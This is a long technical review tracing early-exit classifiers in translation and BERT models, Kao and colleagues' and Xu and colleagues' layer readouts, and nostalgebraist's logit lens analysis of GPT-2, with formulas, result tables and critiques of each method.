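The sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the model stops when this value passes a threshold, usually 0.5. The classifier is trained to stop at the earliest block whose top-scoring token is correct. If no block is correct, the formula gives the first block as the target. Training adds the classifier's loss $L_{exit}$ to the main loss and minimises $L_{dec} + \alpha L_{exit}$, where $\alpha$ balances the two. A simpler rule, which needs no training, is to stop as soon as the highest token probability passes a threshold.

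On German–English, the learned rule reached 34.73 BLEU with an average of 1.42 blocks per token, against about 34.8 for an ordinary six-block model. With an average of 1.97 blocks it reached about 35.0, while always stopping at the second block gave 34.35, so varying the number of blocks between tokens helped. The model used more blocks at the start of a sentence and fewer near the end, where the full stop and the end marker are easy to predict.

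The savings were smaller on English–French. A learned rule matched the ordinary model's 43.4 BLEU with an average of 2.40 blocks, and the simple threshold did so with about 2.5. But the simple threshold has to score all 44,000 tokens in the vocabulary after every block. By the paper's formula for computation, with the usual feed-forward width of 4,096 for this size of model, scoring the vocabulary takes about three times as much arithmetic as running a block. Stopping after 2.5 blocks would then take more arithmetic than running all six and scoring once. The learned rule avoids this because it needs only one dot product per block. Classification tasks don't have this problem because they have only a few possible answers.

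### BERT and the final classifier as teacher

Two papers from April 2020 applied early exit to BERT, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. Both first trained the whole model for the task as usual, then froze it and trained the early classifiers. Because the model was frozen, these classifiers are more like probes than those in the translation models.

In *DeeBERT*, Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020) added a linear classifier after every layer and trained the early classifiers on the true labels. They froze the layers during this step because training them for every exit generally makes the last exit less accurate. (The introduction describes joint fine-tuning, but the method section describes two separate stages.) As in BranchyNet, an input exits when the entropy of a classifier's prediction is low enough. On a sentiment task, this cut BERT's running time by 40% and lowered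 accuracy by 0.6 points. On a small dataset about whether one sentence implies another, it cut running time by only 11% for the same loss of accuracy.

Accuracy rose fairly steadily through the layers of BERT. In RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but was trained differently, accuracy stayed flat for a few layers and then rose quickly. Xin and colleagues also tried combining the predictions of several layers, but this brought no significant improvement because the layers tended to make the same mistakes. The reversals that Kaya and colleagues saw in image networks may therefore be less common in BERT.

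Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *FastBERT*, replaced the true labels with the model's own output. They call the final classifier the teacher and the early ones students. If the teacher gives class $k$ a probability of $p_T(k)$ and student $i$ gives it $p_i(k)$, the students minimise

$$L = \sum_{i}\sum_{k} p_i(k) \ln\frac{p_i(k)}{p_T(k)}$$

The training loss is the KL divergence between each student's output distribution and the teacher's, summed over the students. The twelve transformer layers and the teacher stay frozen during this stage. The students need no labels, so they can learn from any amount of unlabelled text.

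Almost three years before the tuned lens, FastBERT used the same kind of target, but for a handful of classes instead of a whole vocabulary. A FastBERT student is a new network that shrinks each hidden state from 768 numbers to 128, applies self-attention across the text and then classifies the result. It takes only about a fortieth of the arithmetic of a transformer layer, but it can combine information from different positions in ways the model hasn't done by that layer. The tuned lens instead applies a translator and then the model's own head to each position separately.

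Liu and colleagues also put the student first in the KL divergence, the reverse of the order in the first section. Their order mainly penalises a student for giving probability to answers that are unlikely under the teacher's distribution, whereas the other order mainly penalises it for giving too little probability to answers that are likely under that distribution. In both orders, the loss is zero only when the two distributions match.

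FastBERT scored 86.64% on Chinese book reviews with less than a quarter of BERT's arithmetic, while BERT scored 86.88%. To test how much distillation helped, Liu and colleagues trained another version in which all the classifiers learned together during fine-tuning. It was 0.1 to 0.8 points less accurate on both datasets they tried, though it was also faster on one of them. The two versions differed both in the early classifiers' target and in whether those classifiers could affect the layers, so the test doesn't show how much the KL target helped. Liu and colleagues wanted a faster classifier rather than a readout faithful to the model.

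*DE$^3$-BERT* (2024) lists these two systems and a third, by Schwartz and colleagues, as pioneers of early exit for BERT-style models. All three stop when a classifier is confident. Among later systems, PABEE instead stops when the predictions from successive layers agree, and BERxiT learns to estimate whether an early prediction is correct.

### Shared heads and missing states

CALM (Schuster and colleagues, 2022) stops a decoder at a layer where confidence in the prediction is high enough and copies that layer's state to the layers above, as Elbayad and colleagues had done. In *DEED*, Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue that this copying seriously harms performance. They worked with models that answer questions about images, such as scanned documents. With a 12-layer decoder, copying lowered the score on one document test from 81.5 to 71.4 out of 100.

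They blame "semantic misalignment", meaning that a state from a low layer doesn't have the form that higher layers normally receive. This is close to what Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. Elbayad and colleagues had found copying almost harmless in their translation model, but their decoder had only six blocks and the task was different. Neither paper tests which difference matters. DEED instead computes the missing states when a later token needs them. It scored 81.9 on the same test and cut the decoder's time from 104 to 46 milliseconds.

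Most earlier systems, including that of Schwartz and colleagues, gave each layer its own head. DEED uses one head for all layers and puts a small adapter between each early layer and the head. The adapter is a linear layer followed by layer normalisation, so if $W$ is the shared head and $A_n$ the linear layer, the prediction at layer $n$ is

$$p_n = \text{softmax}(W \, \text{LayerNorm}(A_n h_n))$$

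DEED's readout is nearly the same as a translator followed by the model's own head, but DEED trains its adapters on the correct answers, together with the rest of the model. The training loss is the average of the losses at all layers, plus the last layer's loss again to keep the final answer accurate.

Tang and colleagues also tested the parts of this design separately. A shared head did worse than separate heads without adapters, but better with them at every layer except the ninth. The linear adapters for each layer helped even though the whole decoder was being trained to make one head work at every depth, so the layers may keep somewhat different encodings even when training rewards a common one. The adapters also add parameters, however, which could explain part of the gain.

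Here too, later layers sometimes turned a correct early answer into a wrong one. Choosing the best layer for each question with hindsight would raise the score from 81.9 to 85.0. In practice, most tokens exited at the first layer, the next largest group exited at the last, and few exited in between.

The basic design from 2016 is still in use. *DistrEE* (2025) applies BranchyNet's side branches and entropy thresholds to image networks that run across several small devices. *A Survey of Early Exit Deep Neural Networks in NLP* (2025) lists versions for translation, for models that handle both images and text, and for image generation.

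Li, Shang and Luo (2026), in *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference*, group early exit with other methods that adjust computation to the input, such as skipping individual blocks or choosing which tokens enter a block. They argue that researchers who claim savings must report more than accuracy: they must also report how many layers ran, or the arithmetic, delay or throughput. In one of their models, the weight given to each layer's update varied by token, but every layer still ran, and the model was 30.8% slower than an ordinary one.

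### How much of an early answer comes from the training

Kaya and colleagues trained each of their networks in two ways, which gives a fairly direct measure of what training for early exits adds. In one version they froze an ordinary network and trained only the early classifiers. In the other they trained the network and the classifiers together from scratch. The table shows accuracy, in percent, when the network could use on average at most a quarter of its full computation:

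| Network | CIFAR-10, frozen | CIFAR-10, trained for exits | Tiny ImageNet, frozen | Tiny ImageNet, trained for exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 34.4 | 36.8 |
| ResNet-56 | 57.6 | 76.2 | 23.9 | 39.0 |
| Wide ResNet | 67.0 | 85.2 | 26.7 | 36.6 |
| MobileNet | 87.9 | 88.2 | 36.0 | 45.3 |

Training for exits helped in every case, but by very different amounts. On CIFAR-10, the two residual networks gained more than 18 points each, and the other two networks gained hardly anything. But on a third dataset, CIFAR-100, the residual network ResNet-56 gained only 0.6 points. These results therefore don't reliably predict a large gain for transformers, which are also residual networks.

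Tang and colleagues found the same kind of effect in a transformer. When they added the early losses during pre-training as well as fine-tuning, the score at the first decoder layer rose by 3 points.

When a model is trained to answer from early layers, its early predictions are partly a product of that training. Dabre and Fujita's model translates almost as well from its second decoder layer as from its sixth, but this doesn't mean that an ordinary translation model's prediction is nearly final by the second layer. DeeBERT, FastBERT and the frozen version of Shallow-Deep Networks use layers that weren't trained for early answers, but they decode them with new classifiers. A good early answer may therefore owe as much to the classifier as to the layer, which is the same difficulty that Hewitt and Liang found with probes.

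## Two papers of early 2020 that reused the model's own output layer

Training no new classifier is one way to ensure that a good early answer comes from the layer itself. In January 2020, about seven months before the logit lens post, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Further Boosting BERT-based Models by Duplicating Existing Layers*, applied BERT's own output head, which had previously received only the last hidden state, to all of its layers. In March 2020, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Word Translation of Transformer Layers*, kept a translation model's classifier frozen and trained only a small linear map in front of it.

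### BERT's head on BERT's other layers

BERT is a masked language model, so its output head learned to predict words masked out of the input. Kao and colleagues ran sentences through the model, applied the head after each layer and took the top-scoring token at every position. This step required no additional training. They call the head a linear classifier, but BERT's standard head also has a hidden layer before the output matrix, unlike GPT-2's.

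Kao and colleagues left every word of the input visible because systems that use BERT for other tasks give it complete sentences, and they wanted to study it under those conditions. They measured token accuracy, the share of positions where the decoded token matched the input token. The sentences came from three standard collections: SST-2 (film reviews labelled by sentiment), SNLI (pairs of sentences, one of which may follow from the other) and SQuAD (passages with questions about them). The paper plots only the SST-2 results and describes the others as similar.

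The study covered BERT-base (12 layers), BERT-large (24 layers) and four sizes of ALBERT, a BERT variant whose layers all share one set of weights. In most of these models, accuracy was above 80% at the intermediate layers. Fine-tuning BERT for a task changed the result only in the last few layers.

The paper follows one review sentence, "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements," through the layers of a 12-layer model. At layer 0 (the embeddings), the head got five tokens wrong, including "fine" for "of". By layer 3 its only mistake was "was" in place of the apostrophe, and at layers 8 and 9 it reproduced the sentence exactly. Errors then returned, with "bittersweet" becoming "bitter souleet" at layer 10 and "it" becoming "album" at layer 11. At the last layer, the sentence had lost its first word and contained "sadseet".

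The wrong guesses, "album" and "sad", both suit a review. A model that has learned to guess words from their surroundings might well drift towards such words in its upper layers, though a single sentence is weak evidence for this. The head had trouble with the first word across the whole dataset, recovering it only 59% of the time. Kao and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

BERT-large was the exception. Its accuracy was far below BERT-base's, especially in the early layers. Kao and colleagues use this to answer the objection that residual connections and layer normalisation would make any such model readable in this way. BERT-large has both and is much less readable, so these features can't be enough on their own, though they may still be necessary. Besides being larger, the BERT-large in the study was trained differently from BERT-base, with all the fragments of a word hidden together.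 The paper doesn't test whether depth, width or this change in training caused the lower accuracy.

### Why the input word comes back

In "The cat sat on the mat", a GPT-style model's hidden state at "sat" begins as "sat" and has to end as a prediction of "on". *interpreting GPT* describes this as a trade-off, since the longer the hidden state resembles the current token, the fewer layers are left to produce the next one. In GPT-2, the early layers "almost never look like the input" when decoded.

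BERT has no such conflict when the word is visible. Its head predicts the word at the same position, so the state at "sat" begins as "sat" and should end as "sat". BERT's training doesn't score most visible words, but it leaves some of the scored words unchanged in the input, and for those the correct prediction is the input word itself. A layer that hardly changes its input will therefore score well on Kao and colleagues' measure.

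Because the input and the target are the same word, an accuracy of 80% at a middle layer could mean either that the layer still holds the input or that it has already formed a prediction. Voita and colleagues avoided this problem in 2019 by using only tokens that had been replaced at random. Another solution would be to hide a word and decode its position layer by layer, since any sensible guess would then have to come from the context. Kao and colleagues excluded hidden words, so they didn't observe a guess forming across the layers.

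Kao and colleagues used the same procedure as the logit lens. They found that a word's identity stays readable through most of BERT, while nostalgebraist found that a guess about the next word develops gradually in GPT-2. A commenter on the logit lens forum post pointed out Kao and colleagues' paper.

The type of model probably explains most of that difference, but not all of it. Belrose and colleagues applied direct decoding to BLOOM and OPT 125M, which both predict the next token, and found that the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. GPT-2's early move away from the input is therefore not a general rule for next-token models.

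### Running the same layer twice

Kao and colleagues reasoned that if one head can decode nearly every layer, the layers must have similar hidden states, and each layer must change its input only a little. The second conclusion doesn't follow from token accuracy alone. In the three-token model from the first section, "cat" has the highest score before and after the later layers, even though their update is nearly twice as long as the state it modifies.

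They tested the idea more directly by inserting copies of existing layers into the models, without any further training, and checking whether the head at the top could still recover the input. BERT-base and ALBERT-base tolerated several extra layers. ALBERT-large, which normally has 24 layers, still recovered most of the input with 50. The two largest ALBERT models lost accuracy faster. If a layer can run twice without much effect on the result, it probably acts somewhat like a copying step, at least for word identity. Other information in the hidden state could still have degraded.

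This suggested a cheap way to deepen a model: duplicate some layers first, then fine-tune as usual. In BERT, each copy could then develop its own weights. These are some of the results, with F1 measuring the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one:

| Model | Layers | SQuAD 2.0, F1 | SNLI, accuracy (%) | SST-2, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 12 (original) | 76.06 | 89.56 | 91.32 |
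| BERT-base | 13 | 76.80 | 89.61 | 90.66 |
| BERT-large | 24 (original) | 84.68 | 91.84 | 93.62 |
| BERT-large | 25 | 84.44 | 91.94 | 93.35 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 (original) | 80.47 | 90.71 | 93.14 |
| ALBERT-base | 20 | 81.56 | 90.50 | 92.81 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 12 (original) | 89.36 | 93.34 | 96.89 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 13 | 89.49 | 93.39 | 96.49 |

The gains are small, and the comparison is a little unfair to the originals. Each original score is an average of three training runs, while each deeper model had one run, and Kao and colleagues tried many depths and reported some of the better ones. But they did not adjust the original training settings for the deeper models, and on SQuAD many depths did better than the original.

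BERT-large gained nothing on SQuAD from any number of extra layers. It was also the model that the head decoded poorly, so the readout may reflect something real about how the layers behave, though the evidence for this is a single exceptional model.

### A learned map into a frozen classifier

Xu and colleagues wanted to know at which layer a translation model turns a source word into a target word. *Machine Translation Weekly 35*, a blog post of 27 March 2020, reported that their preprint had appeared that week and described its method as new. The version with the original title already has the learned map and the frozen classifier, so neither was added for the 2021 conference version, *Probing Word Translations in the Transformer and Trading Decoder for Encoder Layers*.

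They trained a standard English–German transformer with six encoder and six decoder layers and then froze it. For each layer $l$ they trained one matrix $W_l$, which converts the hidden state before it enters the model's classifier:

$$p_l = \text{softmax}(E \, W_l \, h_l)$$

Here $E$ is the frozen classifier matrix, which the model also uses for its source and target embeddings. Each hidden state has 512 dimensions, so $W_l$ has 512 × 512, or about 262,000, trainable parameters. A new classifier for the model's vocabulary of roughly 32,000 tokens would have needed more than 16 million.

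Xu and colleagues trained the matrix on the human translations in the training data. At each position the decoder received the preceding words of the human translation, and the probe predicted the next one. The table gives the probe's accuracy on test sentences and the points it lost when they skipped either the layer's self-attention, which draws on the translation so far, or its cross-attention, which draws on the source sentence.

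| Decoder layer | Accuracy (%) | Loss without self-attention | Loss without cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 13.72 | | |
| 1 | 20.52 | 3.06 | 4.05 |
| 2 | 26.06 | 5.03 | 3.15 |
| 3 | 34.13 | 7.45 | 6.34 |
| 4 | 55.00 | 15.57 | 19.68 |
| 5 | 66.14 | 3.54 | 10.30 |
| 6 | 70.80 | 0.67 | 1.77 |

At layer 0 the hidden state holds only the previous German token, with no information from the English sentence. The probe still scores 13.72%, just by learning which tokens tend to follow others. Xu and colleagues write that their map only converts between vector spaces, without creating new features for translation. This is true in the narrow sense that a matrix can only combine features linearly, but the layer 0 score shows that the map can still learn from the training text.

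The largest rise, of nearly 21 points, comes at layer 4. Skipping cross-attention there causes a drop almost as large, so the layer seems to rely heavily on the source sentence. By layer 6 the prediction is nearly complete, and skipping either step lowers the score by less than two points.

Scores can also rise over fewer layers. Xu and colleagues also trained a model with ten encoder layers and only two decoder layers. Its probes scored 14.04% at the decoder embedding, 37.42% after the first layer and 68.77% after the second. The first layer scored much higher than the first layer of the six-layer decoder, presumably because only one layer remained after it. A low score at an early layer may therefore mean only that many layers remain to finish the prediction.

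### Translations in the encoder

The encoder was harder to probe. It has one hidden state per source token, and a translation usually differs from its source in length and word order. To match them up, Xu and colleagues used the model's own cross-attention. Each of the six decoder layers has eight attention heads, and each head assigns every target position a set of weights over the source positions. This gives 48 matrices $A_i$, which they merged into one:

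$$A = \sum_{i=1}^{48} p_i A_i$$

The probe learns its projection together with the 48 weights $p_i$, which a softmax keeps positive and makes sum to 1. Multiplying the transpose of $A$ by the encoder states produces one mixture of source states for each target position. Each mixture then goes through the learned projection and the frozen classifier, as in the decoder.

Accuracy was 40.73% at the source embeddings and rose at every layer, to 49.22% at the sixth. Xu and colleagues concluded that translation begins at the embedding, before the first encoder layer. *Machine Translation Weekly 35* goes further, suggesting that the encoder does much of the translating and the decoder only puts the words in order.

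However, a probe trained on human translations could learn to translate some words without help from the model. Its 40.73% accuracy at the embeddings therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has translated anything at that stage.

The attention weights borrowed from the decoder could also inflate the scores. The decoder computes them from states that depend on the preceding German words, so they already contain information about which English words matter next. Xu and colleagues argue that the attention brings in nothing from the target side because no decoder state enters the mixture, but target-side information still enters through the weights.

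They also decoded the encoder states without attention, translating each source token in place. The share of matching single words, measured by a version of BLEU that ignores word order, was 33.1 at the embeddings and 48.6 at layer 6, compared with 62.0 for the complete model. Ordinary BLEU reached only 13.45, compared with 33.26 for the complete model, because the German words were still in English order. Much of the word choice can therefore be made from the encoder states without the decoder.

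Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, ran a similar test on translated TED talks. Their single-word score was 15.9 at the embeddings, 32.5 after one encoder layer and 40.5 after six. The first layer doubled the score, whereas in Xu and colleagues' test it added only 2.6 points. The two tests used different models and sentences, so it remains unclear how much translation the embeddings alone support.

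### What the map adds to the frozen classifier

Yan and colleagues' paper also gives a rough idea of what the decoder scores would be without a learned map. They used a transformer of the same size, trained on the same English–German collection, and they say they multiplied each decoder layer's states directly by the model's own classifier.

| Decoder layer | Xu and colleagues, learned map (%) | Yan and colleagues, no map (%) |
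|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 26.1 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 13.1 |
| 4 | 55.0 | 32.6 |
| 5 | 66.1 | 58.3 |
| 6 | 70.8 | 69.4 |

The gap is more than 20 points at each of the first four layers and almost disappears by the last. Representational drift, which the learned map corrects for, would produce a pattern like this. But some of the gap must have another source. A learned map gets nearly 14% from the previous token's embedding alone, so much of the 20.5% at layer 1 could come from the probe having learned which German tokens follow each other. The two columns also come from separately trained models, so the comparison can't be exact.

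Yan and colleagues looked for the cause of hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have almost nothing to do with the source. Using Xu and colleagues' encoder probe, they found that accuracy at the embeddings was 39.0% on all the TED sentences but 28.6% on the hallucinated ones. Because the gap was already there before any encoder layer had run, they traced the problem largely to the embeddings.

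Very free or faulty human translations may be a simpler explanation for at least part of the drop. Yan and colleagues counted a sentence as hallucinated when the model's output had almost no overlap with the human translation, so they may have counted some sentences only because of such translations. The probe's score depends on the same human translation, so it would fall on these sentences even if the embeddings were fine.

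### Xu's decoder probe and the tuned lens, part by part

Three years after Xu and colleagues' preprint, Belrose and colleagues also froze a transformer, trained one map per layer and passed the result to the model's own head. The main text of their paper doesn't cite Xu and colleagues, or Kao and colleagues. The two designs compare as follows:

| Part | Xu and colleagues' decoder probe | Tuned lens |
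|---|---|---|
| Map | One square matrix per layer | One square matrix per layer |
| Bias term | None | One learned vector per layer |
| Head | The model's own classifier, frozen | The model's own final normalisation and unembedding, frozen |
| Training target | The next word of a human translation | The model's own final distribution |
| Model | A translation model with an encoder and a decoder | Language models that predict the next token |
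| Purpose | To find where translation happens, and to improve the model | To follow how a prediction develops |

Xu and colleagues' probe and the tuned lens use nearly the same map and frozen head. In the probe, the matrices of the map and the head multiply into one, so the probe is equivalent to a linear classifier whose weights can vary only in the ways that the model's own classifier allows. In the tuned lens, layer normalisation comes between the two matrices, so they cannot be merged exactly.

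The missing bias term probably matters less than it seems to. A matrix can't add a constant vector to arbitrary inputs. But if some combination of a layer's features has roughly the same nonzero value for every token, the matrix can turn that combination into a nearly constant vector, which has almost the same effect as a bias.

The translation decoder that Xu and colleagues probe is also much like GPT-2. It predicts the next token from the ones before it, and differs mainly in having a source sentence as additional input. In this respect, their decoder readout is closer to the tuned lens than Kao and colleagues' readout of BERT is to the logit lens.

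The main difference is that Xu and colleagues trained their probe to find the correct word, whether or not the model would have chosen it. This may explain why, at the last layer, the probe scored 70.80% and the model's own classifier, without the map, scored 70.56%. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it led Xu and colleagues to train complete models with an extra linear layer before the classifier. These models gained 0.42 BLEU on English–German, 0.37 on English–French and 0.47 on Czech–English, all statistically significant. One reason Xu and colleagues suggest is that the extra layer partly frees the classifier from the constraint of sharing its weights with the embedding matrix.

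Such a gain is welcome if the goal is a better translation model, but it is an error in a readout meant to show the model's own prediction. A translator trained to match the model's own output cannot improve at the last layer, because leaving the state unchanged already gives a KL divergence of zero. FastBERT used the model's own output as a training target in April 2020, only a month after Xu and colleagues' preprint, but with new classifiers instead of the model's own head.

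A learned map trained to match the model's output would still have at least one problem. At the decoder embedding, it would learn which tokens the model tends to predict after a given token, so it could produce a reasonable guess before any layer had run.

Xu and colleagues also used their measurements to speed up translation. Several decoder layers had added little accuracy, and the decoder has to run again for every token of the translation, so they moved layers from the decoder to the encoder. With ten encoder layers and two decoder layers, the model translated 2.32 times as fast as the original and scored slightly higher (28.47 BLEU against 27.96). With eleven and one, the score dropped to 27.02. The 2021 version of the paper reports a larger model, with 18 encoder layers and four decoder layers, that gained 1.42 BLEU and ran 1.4 times as fast.

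## The logit lens post of August 2020

The words that Kao and colleagues decoded from BERT's middle layers were already in its input. A GPT-style model has no access to the next token, so decoding a sensible next token from a middle layer is good evidence of a prediction. In August 2020, nostalgebraist's post *interpreting GPT* traced such predictions through the layers of GPT-2.

### Reading every layer of GPT-2

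Nostalgebraist worked with the largest GPT-2, which has 1,558 million parameters, 48 layers and hidden states of 1,600 numbers. The method takes the output $h_l$ of any block and treats it like the output of the last one:

$$z_l = \frac{h_l - \mu_l}{\sigma_l}, \qquad q_l = \text{softmax}(W z_l)$$

Here $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $h_l$, and $W$ is GPT-2's embedding matrix, which is also its unembedding matrix. One reader doubted that the two matrices were the same, because a popular copy of the code gives them different names. Nostalgebraist replied with the lines of OpenAI's original code that use the same variable for both.

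The first step is layer normalisation without its learned part. According to a note in the post, the plots use block outputs after layer normalisation "but before the learned point-wise transformation", which presumably means before multiplying by $\gamma$ and adding $\beta$. The post doesn't mention applying $\gamma$ and $\beta$ later, before multiplying by $W$. Without them, even the last layer's reading would differ somewhat from the model's real output.

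Leaving them out can also change which token comes first. In the three-token model from the first section, the score for "cat" is the first number in the state and the score for "dog" is the second. If those numbers are 1 and 0.8 after normalisation, "cat" comes first. If $\gamma$ then multiplies them by 0.5 and 1, they become 0.5 and 0.8, and "dog" comes first. Belrose and colleagues' formula for the logit lens uses the model's full final normalisation, as does *transformer-utils*, a PyPI package with a logit lens tool.

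Without $\gamma$ and $\beta$, every normalised state has the same length, 40 (the square root of 1,600). So longer hidden states can't explain why the logit of the top guess tended to rise steadily through the layers. The states must have pointed more closely towards some token's vector, or towards a longer token vector.

For the main example, nostalgebraist chose a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI published that paper after GPT-2, so the model couldn't have memorised it. The passage comes from the middle of the abstract, and the model could see all the text before it. Each plot covers ten tokens, with one column per token and one row for every second layer. There are three kinds of plot:

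- The first shows the top token at each layer, coloured by its logit, and outlines the guesses that match the final one.
- The second shows the rank at each layer of the token that the last layer puts first.
- The third shows the KL divergence between the final distribution and the distribution at each layer.

The ranks and KL divergences measure agreement with GPT-2's final prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. This suits a method meant to show how the model reaches its answers, including wrong ones.

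### From nonsense to a good guess

The earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense. Later layers gave shallow guesses, often with the right part of speech or style, and then better guesses. Some of these stages were missing for some tokens.

Many of the early guesses were wrong but reasonable. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive". After "an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor" (making "autoreceptor"), but GPT-2 later settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million", and the later layers settled on a comma. The text actually continues with "billion".

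The ranks show progress even before a layer's top guess matches the final answer, which may already be among the layer's top three or ten out of more than 50,000 tokens. In most cases the middle layers had narrowed the choice considerably, although the order of the leading candidates could still change. The KL divergence also fell fairly smoothly after the first layer, often reaching a low value long before the last layer.

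Jastrzębski et al. and Kao et al. had already applied an ordinary model's own output layer to its earlier layers. Nostalgebraist did this with a model that generates text, and showed the result as a series of guesses for each token of a passage.

This format shows more than a table of accuracy scores does. When the answer is "billion", "million" and a random word both count as wrong, but "million" suggests that the model is already predicting a large number. Scores can also make a poor readout look good. In *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2*, one version of a newer method scored better than the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers, but its top guesses for all the prompts came from nine generic filler tokens.

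The format covers very little text. The post shows only a few passages and gives no averages over a dataset, so its general statements about GPT-2 rest on a few plots that the reader has to judge by eye.

### "Plasma" and repeated text

Sometimes the best prediction is a copy of an earlier word. To see how GPT-2 handles this, nostalgebraist wrote a short text with the phrase "when people say plasma" in each of its first two sentences, so that the model has to predict "plasma" after the second "say". GPT-2 predicted the word correctly, but "plasma" ranked low in the decoded layers until the very end.

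Nostalgebraist found this surprising because the repetition is plain in the input, and a simple rule of continuing any repetition would give the answer at once. Instead, the model seemed to lose the pattern and recover it much later. The post concludes that GPT-2 must keep enough information about "plasma" to copy it, but retrieves that information only in the last layers.

The information is probably stored at the first "plasma", since the hidden state at "say" starts as the embedding of "say" and the word has to come from another position. Attention can copy it over at any layer, but the logit lens can't show exactly when this happens. The model may have copied the word well before the end, in a form that the output head can't decode, and converted it only in the last few layers.

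A second example was a text that repeated itself exactly. The upper half of the network predicted the repetition, but the lower half still didn't after several repeats.

In Voita and colleagues' study, a masked language model's hidden states lost information about their own token and then recovered it near the top layer. One reader compared this with the "plasma" result and wondered whether a large enough GPT-style model might do the same. The two cases are rather different, though, because the masked model recovered the token at its own position, while GPT-2 predicted "plasma" at the position before it.

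### Why does the input disappear?

The post attributes the readable layers to residual connections and weight decay, which imply that each layer changes the hidden state only a little. The layers should then change gradually from resembling the input to resembling the output, as Nostalgebraist expected. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to decode hidden states, so decoding the embedding gives back the input token with a probability close to 1. But after a single layer, the decoded distribution already looked more like the final one, 47 layers later, than like the input. The post's explanation accounts for the smooth changes after that, but not for the initial jump.

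One possible answer the post considers is that the model might keep "plasma" as a prediction of the kind of word that usually follows it. Nostalgebraist wasn't convinced. GPT-2's layers don't share weights, so each layer would have to learn separately how to convert between a word and its usual successors, which seems wasteful. If the idea were right, the earliest readings should also look like guesses made without context. Many did, but just as many were odd words like "Garland".

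A reader suggested that the jump should be expected, because the embedding contains only one word, while the first block can use hundreds of words of context. This is a good reason to expect the prediction to improve sharply at the first layer, but it doesn't explain why the input word becomes hard to read there. A later experiment by Belrose and colleagues supports the idea that the first layer is special. When they removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B, another GPT-style model, one at a time, only removing the first layer did serious damage.

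### A correction from two readers

Some of the jump came from how nostalgebraist measured it. The original plots used the divergence from the final prediction, $D_{KL}(\text{final} \,\|\, \text{layer})$, and the post described the values as if they were positions on a path from input to output. In the comments, a reader called Gurkenglas pointed out that these plots were incomplete. KL divergence is asymmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour can't be shorter than the direct route. A layer can therefore be close to both the input and the output by this measure, even when those two are far apart.

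The three-token model shows how misleading the path picture can be. Suppose the model has just read "the", and the embedding decodes to a probability of 0.998 for "the" and 0.001 for each of the other tokens. After the first layer, the reading is 0.4 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.3 for "the". The final prediction is the same as before, about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.001. The KL divergences, in nats, are then:

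| Measure | Embedding | First layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the final prediction, $D_{KL}(\text{final} \,\|\, \text{layer})$ | 6.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| From the input, $D_{KL}(\text{input} \,\|\, \text{layer})$ | 0 | 1.2 | 7.1 |

The model seems to make nine tenths of its progress toward the final prediction in the first layer according to the first row, but only about a sixth according to the second, although both rows describe the same three distributions. The first divergence is so large because the embedding gives almost no probability to "cat" and "dog", the only tokens that the final prediction favours. Any move away from such a confident wrong reading makes the divergence fall steeply.

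Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested measuring each layer against the input as well, and nostalgebraist added the results to the post. The divergence from the input still jumped quickly after the embedding, but the jump was far smaller. It never reached 30, whereas the divergence from the final prediction had gone far beyond that. This was not visible in the original plots because their colour scale stopped at 30.

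The addendum also gives the rank of the input token at each layer. The token dropped down the ranking quickly at first, but then often stayed in the hundreds or thousands. A random token would rank about 25,000th on average, so the decoded states still contained some trace of the input.

This trace was stronger for some tokens than for others, and it varied even between occurrences of the same token. The ranks of the three commas in the passage from the GPT-3 abstract developed very differently. The first "plasma" in the other text kept a strikingly high rank. Nostalgebraist guessed that the early layers preserve rare or surprising tokens so that later layers can copy them, while more predictable tokens fade. But "G" and "PT", the two tokens of "GPT", weren't well preserved in the abstract, even at the name's first appearance. Nostalgebraist also doubted whether rank was the right way to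 measure preservation.

### Information that the lens can't show

GPT-2 must keep more of its input than the lens shows. In the comments, nostalgebraist described a case where losing the input would be a problem. If the model predicts the next token badly, its late layers hold a wrong prediction at one position, while at the next position a prediction of the following token has already replaced the true token. The late layers would then be unable to recover the true token from either position. The early layers can't compensate for this in advance, because they run before the wrong prediction has formed.

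Nostalgebraist's first idea for a remedy was to feed the true token's embedding into the late layers while the model generates text. On reflection this seemed premature, because GPT-2 handles surprising words such as "plasma" well and so must have some way to reach them.

Another reader proposed looking for the missing input by training a linear map at each layer to reconstruct the input token. The map's weights might show whether the model stores the token indirectly, through its guess about the next one, or in parts of the hidden state that hardly affect the output. Nostalgebraist liked the test but doubted that any part of the state would be free for this, since the model has to fit 50,257 tokens into 1,600 dimensions and should need every dimension to do so. Elhage and colleagues later found that token vectors leave most of the dimensions largely free, which suggests there may be room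 after all.

Nostalgebraist called the method a "lens" because it is one way of extracting information from the hidden states, and expected those states to contain other information that scores over tokens can't show. A layer that decodes to nonsense may therefore still be computing something useful, and a low rank for the input token doesn't mean that the model has lost the information about it.

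### GPT-Neo and the last block

On 17 May 2021 nostalgebraist added a link to a new notebook, *logit lens on non-gpt2 models + extensions*. The notebook applies the lens to models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, including CTRL and GPT-Neo, a family of open GPT-3-style models from the research group EleutherAI. It also separates the contributions of the attention and feed-forward parts of each block.

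The lens worked reasonably well on GPT-2 models of different sizes but failed on GPT-Neo. In a later forum comment about the notebook, Arora wrote that the lens produced extremely unlikely tokens at every GPT-Neo layer before the last. It worked slightly better on the larger GPT-Neo models, where the output made some sense at a few layers.

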